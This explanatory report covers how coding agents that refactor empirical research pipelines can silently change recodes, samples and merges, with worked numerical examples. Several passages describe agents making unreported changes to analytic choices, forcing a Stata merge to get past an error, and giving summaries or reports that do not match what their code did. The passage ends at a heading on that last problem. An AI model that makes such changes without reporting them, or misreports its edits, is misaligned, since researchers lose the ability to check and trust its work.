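# Coding agents in empirical research and silent changes to analytic choices

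## Research pipelines, analytic choices and coding agents

Empirical research in economics, political science, sociology and health depends on computer scripts. The chain of scripts that turns raw data, such as survey answers, into a paper's tables and figures is called the study's pipeline. Rainey (2026), in *On AI for Quantitative Social Science*, examined several archives of political science code and estimated that a typical project has one to six scripts and 500 to 2,500 lines of code. Many authors publish a replication package containing their scripts, the data and instructions for running the scripts.

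Researchers used to write and revise these scripts by hand. Many now give part of the work to a coding agent, an AI system that reads files and writes, runs and revises code over many steps with little supervision. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A chatbot returns its answer in a chat window, whereas an agent can create and edit scripts and datasets, run the scripts, look for errors and try again, as Brookings' *The train has left the station* explains. An agent can therefore reorganize a whole pipeline in an afternoon, but it can also change what the pipeline computes without causing any script to fail.

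### From raw file to table

In a hypothetical but ordinary study, researchers use a survey of 3,000 adults to test whether people with longer commutes are less satisfied with their lives. The data have one row per person.

The pipeline first imports the survey file. The same answer may be imported as a number (2) or a label ("fairly satisfied"), and the researcher has to choose which one later scripts will use. If the survey organization has issued a corrected file, the researcher also has to choose between the original and corrected releases.

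The next step is the recode, which applies the variable coding, the rule that turns raw answers into the values used in the analysis. If the survey organization records a refusal to state one's income as 999,996, the script must set that value to missing, because it is a sentinel code, a number that stands for "no answer". Nobody would defend treating it as an income, so doing that is a coding error, a term that covers any mistake in an analysis script and not only mistakes in variable coding. For the satisfaction question, some people answered "don't know". One researcher would treat these answers as missing, another would place them at the middle of the scale, and each could defend the decision. This is an analytic choice, a decision that can affect the result and on which competent researchers could differ.

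The script then restricts the data with a sample rule, a condition that decides who enters the analysis. For a study of commuting, the researcher keeps employed people aged 18 to 64. The researcher could keep those who work from home and record their commute as zero minutes, or drop them because the question does not apply to them.

The script then uses region codes to merge in a second file containing each region's unemployment rate. Some codes will have no match, perhaps because two regions were combined after the survey. The researcher can drop respondents with those codes, keep them but leave the rate blank, or assign them the rate of the new, larger region. If the study had pooled surveys from several years or countries, it would also have needed harmonization, which means making variables from different sources comparable.

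Readers of the paper see more of estimation than of any other step. The researcher picks a statistical model, the control variables, the survey weights and the method for calculating standard errors, which measure the uncertainty around an estimate. Many regression commands drop any person with a missing value on any variable in the model, so the decision about "don't know" answers three steps earlier helps determine who is in the sample.

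Finally, the script exports a table. Someone still has to decide which of several models goes into the main text, and whether to report the effect per minute of commuting or per ten minutes.

A methods section might cover the model, the sample rule and the weights. It may mention how the researcher coded regions and handled "don't know" answers only in a footnote, or not at all, in which case the script is the only record of those choices.

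### What researchers ask agents to do with old code

Pepinsky, in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, found Claude Code remarkably good at moving a dataset between the statistics programs Stata and R, at reading a codebook, and at cleaning data. He also noted that if the user does not name a statistical model, it will guess one, and that the guess is usually correct.

*AI Coding Agents for Economics Research* (Rieber, 2026) includes a workshop exercise from Ulm University in which students and postdocs use Claude Code to turn a messy project folder into a replication package that meets American Economic Association standards. The data come from a published experiment on how the wording of a question affects organ donor registration. The folder contains R scripts with names like "analysis_v2_FINAL.R" and "make figs.R", data files scattered among the code, file paths that work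 on only one computer, and exploratory scripts mixed in with the final analysis. It has no master script or documentation.

The user first writes an instruction file that the agent reads at the start of each session. The agent then reads every script, proposes a plan and waits for approval. After approval, it copies the data into a protected folder, rewrites each script, adds a master script that runs the others in order, drafts the documentation, runs everything and fixes whatever breaks. Rieber says this takes 10 to 30 minutes. He advises researchers to delegate renaming, reformatting and documentation, but to choose the estimator and standard errors themselves.

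The exercise also supplies an eight-item checklist that the agent can run on the finished package. The checks include whether the master script completes without errors, whether every listed table and figure exists, and whether the raw data are byte-for-byte identical to the originals. None of them compares the numbers in the new tables with those in the old ones, so a package could pass all eight even if its finding had changed. Rieber leaves that comparison to the researcher, who should stop and investigate if an effect that used to be 0.08 now comes out at 0.12.

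### Why refactoring is hard to pin down in research code

Fowler (2004), in *Definition Of Refactoring*, describes refactoring as a change to the internal structure of software that makes it easier to understand and modify "without changing its observable behavior". Splitting one long script into six is refactoring only if the six produce the same results as the original.

"Observable behavior" is hard to define. As the programming blog The Code Whisperer points out, a determined critic can object that almost any non-trivial edit risks changing some observable behavior. A reorganized pipeline may run faster, sort its rows differently or change a coefficient in the ninth decimal place, and a researcher would ignore all of these differences. The same researcher would care a great deal if the sample shrank by 40 people, even if the main coefficient still rounded to the same figure. Somebody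 therefore has to specify which outputs must stay fixed before anyone can tell whether an edit was a refactoring.

Commercial software developers do much of this work with tests, which are small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the output with the expected answer. Researchers have far fewer tests. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists who program* (2025) reports that researchers use testing, code review and version control inconsistently, if at all, and that some scientific software has no known right answer to test against. *Do Research Software Engineers and Software Engineering Researchers Speak the Same Language?* (2025) observes that many developers of research software write only a few sample input and output tests, partly because they regard the code as a short-lived prototype.

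That leaves the paper as the only written specification, but it is incomplete and can describe the code incorrectly. Rainey gives the example of a paper that describes a prior distribution (the range of values treated as plausible before the data are used) as "N(0, 2)", where 2 is a variance. The paper's script passes the same 2 to Stan, a program for statistical modeling, which reads it as a standard deviation. The prior in the model that ran therefore had a variance of 4, not 2. An agent asked to tidy this script could defensibly keep the 2, which preserves both the behavior and the discrepancy, or correct the value to match the paper. The correction may well be an improvement, but it is not refactoring, because the estimates could change. The researcher needs to know which option the agent chose.

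Everyday requests can also mix reorganizing code with changing the analysis. In one of his example prompts, Rieber asks the agent to "refactor" an analysis script, but also to read the data from a different file format and use a different regression command. In his instruction file, he tells the agent to use standard errors that allow for unequal variance unless a comment in the script indicates otherwise. If the old script computed conventional standard errors and had no such comment, the reorganized package will report different ones. The coefficients will not change, but a result near the threshold of statistical significance could cross it.

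### Loud failures, silent changes and approved changes

Errors introduced by editing a pipeline differ mainly in who notices them. A loud failure is a script that stops, or that does not return every result asked for. For example, if an agent moves a data file, the import step cannot find it and R prints an error. This delays the work but puts no false number into a paper, and agents are good at repairing it because they read the error message and try again.

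A silent change alters what the code computes, raises no error and is not reported to the researcher. Suppose the commuting study has 2,000 people left in its sample, of whom 1,970 report incomes averaging 40,000 and 30 refused to answer. If a rewritten script loses the line that sets 999,996 to missing, the average income rises to about 54,400. The software raises no error because 999,996 is a valid number. The regression still runs and produces a table, but its income control now mostly measures who declined to answer.

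The fact that code runs is poor evidence that its results are right. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) measured task completion and accuracy separately across 54 papers. It found that Claude Code completed every task but got 93.4% of them right, so all of its errors came from code that ran.

An approved change also alters the computation, but the researcher knows about it and wants it. Rieber's example is an instruction to recalculate the standard errors in one table by grouping participants who took part in the same session, which is meant to change the numbers.

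A silent change differs from an approved one in what the researcher knew. The code may be identical in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart by reading the final script. The distinction is also less clear in practice. An agent may mention a dropped filter deep in a long summary, and the researcher may accept the summary without reading that far. Rieber warns that such summaries "are narratives, not audits" and tells researchers to read the line-by-line record of edits. Even researchers who do look may still defer to the agent. In an experiment by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, practitioners went along with the option their agent favored on 86% of analytical decisions.

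The US National Academies define computational reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. This standard is useful, but a pipeline can meet it and still be wrong. If a script treats refusals as incomes of 999,996, it will do so every time, on every computer. American Laboratory's *A Critical Review of Reproducibility and Replicability from the NAS in 2019* likewise concludes from the Academies' report that an undetected fault in the code gives the same wrong result on each run.

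Conversely, a sound analysis can fail to reproduce because its authors left a file out of the replication package. Mismatches are common. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an automated check on 4,452 replication packages from five economics journals, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A flag marks a difference between the code's output and the printed findings, but does not show which is right or whether the difference matters.

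A coding agent that refactors a faulty pipeline without changing its behavior will preserve the fault. An agent may also change the behavior by mistake, which could remove the fault or add another. If the researchers then publish only the new version, its results will reproduce exactly, so rerunning the published code will not reveal the change.

### How many researchers use coding agents

The best figures on use come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and has an interest in how widely researchers adopt it. *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent regularly, meaning more than once a week. The rate of regular use was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% in public health. Just over a quarter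 of doctoral students and postdocs were regular users, compared with less than half that share of tenured professors, so the people using agents are often the ones who write the code.

The sample was not representative. Respondents had signed up for a study that offered Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects them to use AI more than the people who ignored the invitation. On the other hand, the question covered only command-line agents, so it missed researchers who used agents solely through desktop apps.

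The survey was the starting point of a randomized trial. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that gave 400 researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents two months of free access to Claude Code, and followed them and a control group for six months. The control group had 560 researchers and the team registered its outcomes in advance, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*. MIT's Sloan School of Management funded the trial and Anthropic supplied accounts and computing, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다*. However, one of the three authors works at Anthropic, and another took a paid position there during the study.

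Regular use among the social scientists surveyed doubled from 20% in March to 40% in October 2026. The free accounts do not explain the rise because, according to 송, this figure covers only respondents unaffected by the treatment. At six months, 46% of the researchers given access were regular users, compared with 27% of the control group.

Access to Claude Code changed which parts of a project involved AI. In the group given the tool, 34% used AI for data cleaning, compared with 25% of the control group. The shares were 42% and 35% for analysis, and 39% and 28% for robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under different assumptions. Recoding, filtering and merging are largely part of data cleaning, so the tool is spreading at the stage where papers tend to document choices least.

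The researchers given access also reported starting 14% more empirical projects. They did not clearly produce more papers. Faisal reports a 3.5% increase, with a confidence interval from a 6.4% fall to a 14.5% rise, and six months is a short time to finish a paper. A seller would be unlikely to advertise this result, which makes the trial somewhat more credible. The quality of the papers did not clearly differ either, but the grader was Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 5.5, and a score for a finished paper is weak evidence about the scripts behind it.

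## How a rewritten recode changes a variable

Researchers can have good reasons to ask an agent to rewrite a recode. In February 2026, tidyverse's *dplyr 1.2.0* (2026) announced new recoding functions for dplyr, an R package that many researchers use to prepare data. Posit (2026), the company behind the package, says the release also deprecates an older function, case_match(). Deprecated functions still work, but the developers may remove them later, so an agent that modernizes an old script will probably replace them. The new recode is often shorter and easier to read, but it can give the same people different values.

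The damage depends on who gets a wrong value. Adding 1 to everybody's answer changes a regression's constant (the predicted outcome when every explanatory variable is zero) but not the slope. Putting people in the wrong group more or less at random moves an estimate toward zero. If 10% of the people in each of two groups really belong in the other, the difference between the groups shrinks by a fifth. If the wrong values go mostly to one kind of person, or the recode reverses the scale, the estimate can change sign.

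### Sentinel codes

A single survey can use several sentinel codes for the same answer. RLMS-HSE's *Missing Values* shows that a Russian household survey coded "doesn't know" as 97, 997, 9997 or 99997. An old script may have dozens of lines that each set one variable's codes to missing. An agent might delete some of these lines because they look redundant, or replace them all with one rule, such as "set every negative number to missing". A reader of the new script then sees a short, consistent rule instead of many separate lines.

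Such rules fail because the same number can mean different things in different variables. UK Biobank, a large British health study, usually stores non-answers as -1 and -3, but -10 can mean "Less than a year" and -7 "None of the above". *ITU-DESC* (2026), a study of dementia risk, therefore used the written description of each coding, rather than the minus sign, to identify non-answers. It set almost 4 million values in 1,336 variables to missing.

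IPUMS, a census data archive, lists an income variable from the 1970 US census in which -99 means a loss of $9,900 or more and 999 means no income. Removing negative numbers would delete the people with the largest losses, and removing 999 would delete people whose income was zero. The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a US health survey, asks on how many of the past 30 days a person's health was not good. CDC's *Calculated Variables in the 2023 BRFSS Data File* (2024) lists 77 and 99 as non-answers but 88 as "none". A script that sets all three codes to missing drops the healthiest respondents, while one that leaves 88 unchanged records them as having 88 days of poor health out of 30.

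Small codes are harder to spot. In a 2011 survey in Bosnia and Herzegovina, in UNHCR's data library, the household income variable uses 8 for "don't know" and 9 for "no answer". Of the 1,036 households, 256 have one of these codes. If the other 780 had an average income of 1,000, leaving the codes in would lower the average to about 755, and the largest value in the data would look normal. In DataFirst's *Omnibus Survey 1995, Round 1* (2013), from South Africa, the income variable uses 0 for "don't know" and 1 for "no income", so a reader could easily mistake the 239 people coded 0 for the poorest in the sample.

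The code 999,996 in the family income variable of the 1996 International Social Survey Programme can be mistaken for a real income. According to GESIS, the archive that holds the data, the survey recorded income in national currencies, including monthly amounts in Spanish pesetas and Hungarian forint. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found that the paper their agents tried to reproduce did not document this code.

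Developers can give an agent the missing-value codes in advance. *EDM-ARS* (2026), an AI system for education research, has a registry of seven negative codes and is instructed to set them all to missing before filling in any missing values. This works for the survey the registry covers, where -7 means "not administered", but in UK Biobank -7 can be a valid answer.

An agent can also go wrong by removing a recode that the researchers intended. The analysis plan in *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) gives "don't know" answers the median value on most survey scales. Because this turns a non-answer into a middling opinion, an agent might mistake it for a bug and set those answers to missing, which would replace one analytic choice with another.

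### A worked example with 40 missing incomes

Suppose that 960 of 1,000 respondents report incomes averaging 40,000, and the other 40 have the code 999,996 for "no answer". If a line in the script sets this code to missing, the mean is 40,000. If a rewrite omits that line, the mean becomes (960 × 40,000 + 40 × 999,996) / 1,000, or about 78,400. The median hardly changes, because it only moves from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of the reported incomes. Checking the maximum would reveal the error.

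Now suppose the researcher wants to know how much more graduates earn. Of the 960 people who reported an income, 480 are graduates averaging 45,000 and 480 are non-graduates averaging 35,000. The slope on a yes/no variable is the difference between the two means, so the correct estimate is 10,000. If incomes within each group have a standard deviation of 20,000, the standard error is about 1,300. With the codes left in, the result depends on who the 40 are:

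| Treatment of the 40 non-answers | Estimated graduate advantage | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Set to missing | 10,000 | 1,300 |
| Left in: 20 graduates, 20 non-graduates | 9,600 | 12,000 |
| Left in: 30 graduates, 10 non-graduates | 46,500 | 11,800 |
| Left in: 10 graduates, 30 non-graduates | -27,300 | 11,800 |

When graduates and non-graduates refuse equally often, the estimate barely changes but its standard error grows ninefold, so a clear finding becomes statistically insignificant. When non-graduates refuse more often, graduates appear to earn less, and this false result is significant at the 5% level. Each false income is about 960,000 too high, so each percentage point of difference in refusal rates moves the estimate by about 9,600, nearly the size of the true effect.

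The error has a different effect when income is the explanatory variable. Suppose life satisfaction rises by 0.1 points for every extra 10,000 of income. If the 40 are as satisfied as everyone else on average, leaving the codes in the data cuts the slope to about 0.001, because nearly all the variation in the income variable now comes from the gap between real incomes and 999,996. If they are less satisfied than everyone else by a little over 0.1 points, the slope turns negative.

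In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested whether people notice this kind of error. They gave applicants for research jobs at the World Bank data from a made-up trial of a teaching program in two states. In the data dictionary, a test score of 99 meant "missing". With the 99s removed, the program had almost no effect. With them left in, it appeared to lower scores by 0.16 standard deviations in one state and raise them by 0.15 in the other. Among applicants who could run a regression and saw the positive result first, only 7.8% caught the error. Seeing the negative result first, which contradicted the earlier studies they had been shown, raised detection by only about 1.4 percentage points, a borderline statistically significant estimate. Ferman and Finamor built the data to produce these false effects, so the size of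 the effects doesn't show how much such errors distort ordinary studies. The low detection rate is more informative, since the applicants had the dictionary and knew that someone would assess their work.

### Reversed scales

Many questionnaires measure an attitude with several statements, some worded positively and some negatively. Before adding up the answers, a script has to reverse some of them so that a high number always means the same thing.

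The Rosenberg scale measures self-esteem with ten statements, such as "I am a person of worth" and "I certainly feel useless at times". The US survey NLSY79 gives "strongly agree" the lowest number, so agreeing that one feels useless already lowers the score. Agreeing with a positive statement lowers it too, which is why the script has to reverse the five positive statements, as National Longitudinal Surveys' *Attitudes & Expectations* instructs. If answers run from 0 to 3, the script subtracts each answer to those five statements from 3.

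If an earlier script has already reversed and saved the answers to the five negatively worded items on a ten-item self-esteem scale, a new scoring function may reverse them again. The new code looks right because it matches the scale's manual. But the second reversal undoes the first, so higher scores on those five items again mean lower self-esteem. If an intervention raises self-esteem by 0.1 points on every correctly scored item, the correct total rises by 1 point, but the faulty total does not change.

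An agent can also reverse the wrong five items. UC Santa Cruz's *Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale* reverses the negative statements because it gives "strongly agree" the highest value. Someone who knows this version would find it natural to reverse the negative statements in NLSY79 too. All ten items would then run backwards, and each person's total would be 30 minus the correct one. Every slope would keep its size and standard error but change sign. Researchers often check a scale by testing whether its items correlate with one another. This check would catch a scale with half its items backwards, but it gives the same result whether all the items are backwards or none are.

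Reversing an item can also hide codes for missing answers. NLSY79 stores a refusal as -1, and reversing it by subtracting from 3 gives 4, which is higher than any real answer. The official scoring code from the National Longitudinal Surveys therefore reverses only values of zero or more, and later checks that every answer lies between 0 and 3. A shorter rewrite that reverses and sums the items without these two steps counts each refusal on a positively worded item as higher self-esteem than any real answer could indicate.

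Another scale in the same survey, the Rotter scale, measures whether people think they control their own lives. Respondents choose between two statements in each of four pairs. The official code scores the fourth pair in the opposite direction from the first three. An agent could easily mistake this reversal for an error and use a loop to score all four pairs the same way, especially as the user guide describes each as "constructed in the same manner". People who feel most in control would then score 7 instead of 4, and those who feel least in control 13 instead of 16. If some cause affects the answers to all four pairs equally, its estimated effect on the total would be halved.

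### Categories and reference groups

Numeric codes for categories can look like quantities. BRFSS's *LLCP 2023 Codebook Report* (2024) numbers Alabama 1, Alaska 2 and Arizona 4, and lists the variable's type as "Num". A script has to mark the variable as categorical, which takes only a few characters in R or Stata. If a rewrite drops those characters, "state" still appears among the control variables and the model looks unchanged. But the model now fits the same change in the outcome for each one-unit step in the state number, so it no longer accounts for most differences between states. This can move the main estimate in either direction. One clue is a single state coefficient in place of dozens, but papers rarely print these coefficients.

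An agent can also misread the order of categories. BRFSS codes self-rated health from 1 for excellent to 5 for poor, and the CDC groups codes 1 to 3 as "good or better". An agent might translate "at least good" as "3 or more", which sounds right but selects people in good, fair and poor health. Suppose 500 people in excellent or very good health average 2 doctor visits a year, 300 in good health average 3, and 200 in fair or poor health average 8. Under the CDC's grouping, people in good or better health average 5.6 fewer visits than the others. Under the agent's rule, the group labeled "good or better" appears to average 3 more. If the agent had kept the direction right but grouped "good" with "fair" and "poor", the gap would have shrunk to 3 visits without changing sign.

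Documentation can lead an agent to reorder categories. For the Rotter scale, the National Longitudinal Surveys' written description gives 3 points to people who feel much closer to the statement about outside control and 4 to those who feel slightly closer. The code below it reverses these two scores, which matches the user guide. An agent that "corrects" the code to match the description would rank mild believers in outside control above strong ones. Swapping two neighboring categories usually weakens an estimate.

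Changing the reference group is often harmless. A regression compares each category with one that it leaves out. If average outcomes are 50 in the North, 47 in the East and 45 in the South, leaving out the North gives a constant of 50 and coefficients of -3 for the East and -5 for the South. Leaving out the South gives a constant of 45 and coefficients of 2 for the East and 5 for the North. The predictions are identical, but a reader who compares only the signs or significance stars might think the finding had changed.

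Renaming a category can change a regression's reference group. By default, R orders text categories alphabetically and leaves out the first, so renaming "Employed" to "Working" in a list with "Retired" and "Unemployed" makes retired people the reference group. The change matters more if the model lets a program's effect differ between groups. The coefficient labeled "program" is then the effect in the reference group only, so its sign changes if the program helps workers and harms retirees.

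### Cut points and default values

The CDC puts BRFSS respondents with 14 or more bad days in its worst health group. If the rewritten code uses "more than 14", everyone who answered exactly 14 moves into the middle group. Two weeks is a natural answer, so this could be a lot of people. The difference between the groups may shrink or grow, but it is unlikely to change sign if the outcome worsens steadily with each bad day. The change matters more when the cut point determines who received a treatment. If a benefit starts at age 65 and the new code uses "over 65", people who received it at 65 join the comparison group, which usually makes the estimated effect smaller.

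The order of the rules can matter as much as the cut points. In dplyr, case_when() applies the first rule that fits a value. The tidyverse guide sorts runners into tier A if their time is under 23 minutes, B if under 27, C if under 30 and D if under 33. If an agent lists the same rules from slowest to fastest, the cut points stay the same and the list looks just as tidy, but every runner under 33 minutes lands in tier D.

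Many recodes end with a default, a value for every case the earlier rules did not cover. The CDC's code for bad health days first handles the non-answers (77 and 99), then 88, which means no bad days, then 1 to 13 days, and puts everyone else in the worst group. If a rewrite drops the line for 77 and 99, people who gave no usable answer are grouped with the sickest respondents. If it drops the line for 88, the healthiest respondents are put in that group, which could easily reverse a finding. In both cases, the remaining rules still look like a sensible division into groups.

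Replacing one recoding function with another can change what happens to values that the researcher did not list. The examples in R Documentation's *recode* show that the old recode() keeps these values, whereas its successor case_match() keeps them only with an extra instruction. The newest functions differ in the same way. According to tidyverse's *Recode and replace values*, recode_values() turns unlisted values into missing ones by default, while replace_values() keeps them. A reader comparing the old and new scripts would see the same pairs of values in the same order.

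Neither default is always right. CDC's *Public-Use Data Files Errata* warns that a programming error left some variables in a national health survey with 9998 where the documentation says 9999. If a lookup table follows the documentation, replace_values() would keep 9998 as a real measurement, and recode_values() would correctly make it missing. But recode_values() would also make a valid answer missing if the researcher forgot to list it, and a regression would then drop that person.

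As a third option, both recode_values() and case_when() can stop with an error when a value matches no rule. This would have exposed the stray 9998. It does not catch values that the script lists but codes wrongly, such as when a scale item is reversed in the wrong direction.

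## How filters, duplicates and merges change the sample

Unlike recodes, which change people's values, filters, merges and the removal of duplicates change which people are in the data. A rewritten script can keep all of these steps and still select different people. Losing 5% of the sample at random leaves the estimate about right and increases its standard error by less than 3%, but the estimate shifts if the people lost differ from the rest in ways that matter for the outcome.

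### Filters in a different order

Many filters give the same result in any order. Keeping employed people and then people aged 18 to 64 leaves the same rows as applying those filters in reverse order, because each filter uses only the values in a person's own row. Order matters when a step also depends on other rows, as when a script keeps each person's first interview, trims the top 1% of incomes or requires at least three interviews per person.

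Suppose a panel survey interviews the same people repeatedly, including a woman at 24 and again at 26. The script keeps each person's first interview, then drops interviews with anyone under 25. This removes the woman from the sample, because her first interview was at 24. If an agent swaps the two steps, the script drops her interview at 24 and then keeps the one at 26 as her earliest remaining interview, so she stays in the sample.

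The effect on the sample can be large. Suppose that of 1,000 women in such a panel, 400 had their first interview at 25 or later, and 60% of them were employed at that interview. Another 500 joined before 25 and were interviewed again at 25 or later, when 70% were employed. The remaining 100 left the panel before turning 25. The original order gives a sample of 400 and an employment rate of 60%, and the reverse order gives 900 and about 66%. Either could be right, depending on whether the researcher wants only women who joined at 25 or later or every woman's first interview from that age on. An agent may move the age rule just because scripts run faster and look tidier with the simple filters at the top.

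*CDR-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models respect the order of steps when cleaning text. Removing personal details shortens a document, so it may pass a minimum-length filter before the removal but fail it afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 handled 62% of tasks correctly when the filter came before the edits and 15% when it came after them. This evidence applies only indirectly to coding agents, because the models edited the text themselves, with their reasoning modes switched off. An agent instead writes a script that runs the steps exactly in the order written, though it can still write them in the wrong order.

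A filter can also break a merge later in the script. Some scripts combine two files by position, putting row 10 of one next to row 10 of the other. If a new filter removes row 3 from only one file, every later row is paired with the wrong row. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of cybersecurity rules, describes a case in which an earlier filter had shifted the positions in one list. Joining by position then found the right record only 19.7% of the time, but the output still looked plausible. The study joined on dates and record identifiers instead.

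### Missing values and unmatched rows

A cleaning script that removes everyone with a missing value on any variable in the file can drop more people than the regression command would. R's drop_na() does this unless the user names the columns to check.

Suppose the commuting survey asks only parents for the age of their youngest child. Of the 2,000 people in the sample, 800 are parents, so the other 1,200 have a missing value on a variable that isn't in the model. The original script selected the model's variables and then dropped incomplete rows. If a rewrite drops incomplete rows first, only the parents remain. Say ten extra minutes of commuting lower life satisfaction by 0.10 points among parents and 0.02 among everyone else, and both groups have similar commutes. The estimate then changes from about -0.05 to -0.10, even though the regression command is the same in both scripts.

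Merges can remove people too. A left merge (left_join() in dplyr) keeps every row of the main file and leaves blanks where the second file has no match, while an inner merge (inner_join()) keeps only rows with a match in both files. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) show an agent losing a whole year of data this way because one of its two tables had no row for that year.

Switching to an inner merge does the least harm when the model includes the merged variable. If 60 of the 2,000 commuters live in regions with no unemployment rate in the data, a regression that controls for unemployment drops them after either kind of merge. But papers often also report a simpler model without that control, and the inner merge cuts its sample from 2,000 to 1,940.

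The harm is greater when the absence of a match is informative. A hospital file, for instance, has no rows for people who never went to hospital, so a script should keep those people and set their visits to zero. Suppose a study follows 500 insured people, 200 of whom went to hospital an average of three times, and 500 uninsured people, 100 of whom went an average of four times. The insured made 1.2 visits per person and the uninsured 0.8. An inner merge keeps only the people who went to hospital, so the insured appear to average one visit fewer than the uninsured.

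### Merges that multiply rows

A merge can also add rows. In another case from Yan and colleagues, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side but merged them without specifying which rows belonged together. The software therefore paired each row in one ranking with every row in the other and returned 25 rows instead of five.

The same thing happens within groups in a many-to-many merge, where an identifier repeats in both files. *Pipeline Denotational Design* (2026) gives an example from sales data. One table has a row for each customer, sales channel and date, and the other has a row for each customer, product and date. If a customer used three channels and bought four products on one day, merging on customer and date produces 12 rows, and a later sum counts each channel's sales four times. Tests on a small extract can miss this, perhaps because few customers in it have several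 rows in both tables.

In survey research, the same mistake gives large families extra weight. A survey might cover 100 couples with three children each and 100 single parents with one child each, so two-thirds of the 300 adults live in couples. If a script merges the adult file with the child file on household number, each couple produces six rows and each single parent produces one, so adults in couples make up six-sevenths of the rows. Repeated rows also make results look too precise. If every person appears four times, a conventional standard error falls by half, although the extra rows contain no new information.

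Stata handles many-to-many merges differently. For each identifier, its "merge m:m" command pairs the first row in one file with the first row in the other, then the second with the second, so the result depends on how the files are sorted. *AI is writing more research code* (Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones, 2026) warns that the command can match records wrongly and give unstable results, and describes a code-review tool that flags it as a serious problem. An agent may still use "m:m" to get past an error, because Stata's stricter merge commands stop when an identifier that should be unique is not. Switching to "m:m" removes the error, and the analysis can then change without any warning.

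### Which duplicate survives

Suppose a job file has 1,050 rows for 1,000 people because 50 of them hold two jobs. The study needs one row per person, so the script keeps the first row for each. The result has 1,000 rows and 1,000 different people, so a check of either count passes. But the sort order determines which job the script keeps for the 50 people with two.

Suppose a file covers 1,000 people, 50 of whom have two jobs, and a script keeps only the first row for each person. Those 50 people earn 30,000 from their main jobs and 6,000 from their second jobs, and everyone else earns 30,000 on average. If the file is sorted from highest to lowest pay, the script keeps the main jobs and average pay is 30,000. If it is sorted from newest to oldest job, and the second jobs are newer, the script keeps the second jobs and average pay is 28,800. The error is larger for a group that holds more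 of the second jobs. If the file has 500 women and 500 men, and women hold 40 of the 50 second jobs, women's average pay falls by 1,920 and men's by 480, which widens the measured pay gap by 1,440.

The line that sorts the file, and so determines which job is kept, may be far from the line that removes the duplicates. The original author may have sorted by pay to look at the top earners, and an agent could delete that line as clutter. Sorting by person number alone does not determine which job is kept, because Stata orders tied rows at random and can keep a different job from one run to the next. It is safer to write the rule into the script, such as "keep the job with the most hours". A study of total earnings would need to add the pay from both jobs, so keeping only one row would be wrong however the file is sorted.

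Stata normally does not allow users to remove rows that share an identifier but differ in other columns. Singh and colleagues note that "duplicates drop, force" overrides this restriction and keeps whichever row comes first. Leaving duplicates in is also a mistake, and they list duplicate observations among the errors that an audit found in published articles.

### How research teams apply sample rules

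Human researchers also select different people from the same data, even with written instructions. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Pörtner and colleagues, 2025), 146 teams used a large US census survey to estimate, three times each, how eligibility for DACA affected the chance of working full time. DACA is a US program that gives temporary work permits to some undocumented immigrants who arrived as children.

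In the first round, teams designed the study themselves. In the second, they had instructions to compare eligible Mexican-born non-citizens aged 26 to 30 in June 2012 with people aged 31 to 35 who met every condition except age. In the third, the organizers supplied a cleaned file containing only those two groups.

| Round | Median sample size | Middle half of sample sizes | Width of the middle half of estimates (percentage points) |
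|---|---|---|---|
| 1: free design | 179,960 | 61,600 to 356,787 | 3.1 |
| 2: groups defined | 25,414 | 18,981 to 48,125 | 4.0 |
| 3: cleaned data supplied | 17,382 | 17,379 to 17,382 | 2.4 |

Samples shrank in the second round partly because the definition was narrower and included an education rule that the organizers had accidentally left out of the first round. Teams that followed the written definition exactly in the second round should have had roughly the sample that the organizers supplied in the third, but the median team had nearly 50% more rows. The supplied file omitted the year 2012, which probably explains only a small part of the gap.

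The organizers read the teams' code and found that 21 of 145 teams counted people who arrived at age 16 as eligible, although the program required arrival before the 16th birthday. Nine teams applied no citizenship condition when defining the eligible group. Eligible people also had to be high school graduates or military veterans. The survey codes non-veterans as 1 and veterans as 2, but four teams selected 1, so they counted nearly everyone without a diploma as meeting this requirement. The paper's table shows that 47 of the 145 teams (32%) matched the definition of the eligible group exactly, but its text gives the share as 20 to 25%.

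These deviations appear to have affected the estimates. Teams that matched the definition exactly tended to report larger effects, like those most teams found in the third round, while the others stayed closer to the first-round results. The median estimate was 3.2 percentage points in the second round and 5.0 in the third. However, the fall in the spread of estimates between rounds was not statistically significant, and teams agreed on sample size in the third round partly because the organizers told them not to restrict the file further. Peer review between rounds made no consistent difference, but reviewers received only survey answers and a short write-up, so they would rarely have seen a 1 in place of a 2.

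An earlier study of the same kind gave each of two published results to seven researchers. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The influence of hidden researcher decisions in applied microeconomics* (2021), no two researchers reported the same sample size, and the sign of the effect varied for one of the results.

An agent that rebuilds a sample from a paper's wording faces the same task as the teams in the second round. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found that agents could often recover a published result's sign and significance from the methods section, but recovered exact estimates only with the original code. When Serafin Grundl gave agents the DACA question, their median estimates were similar to the human teams', with fewer extreme values, as Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) reports. Similar estimates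 do not establish that the agents selected the right people, since many of the human teams also reached estimates close to one another's with the wrong sample.

### When an agent reports an exclusion that its code did not make

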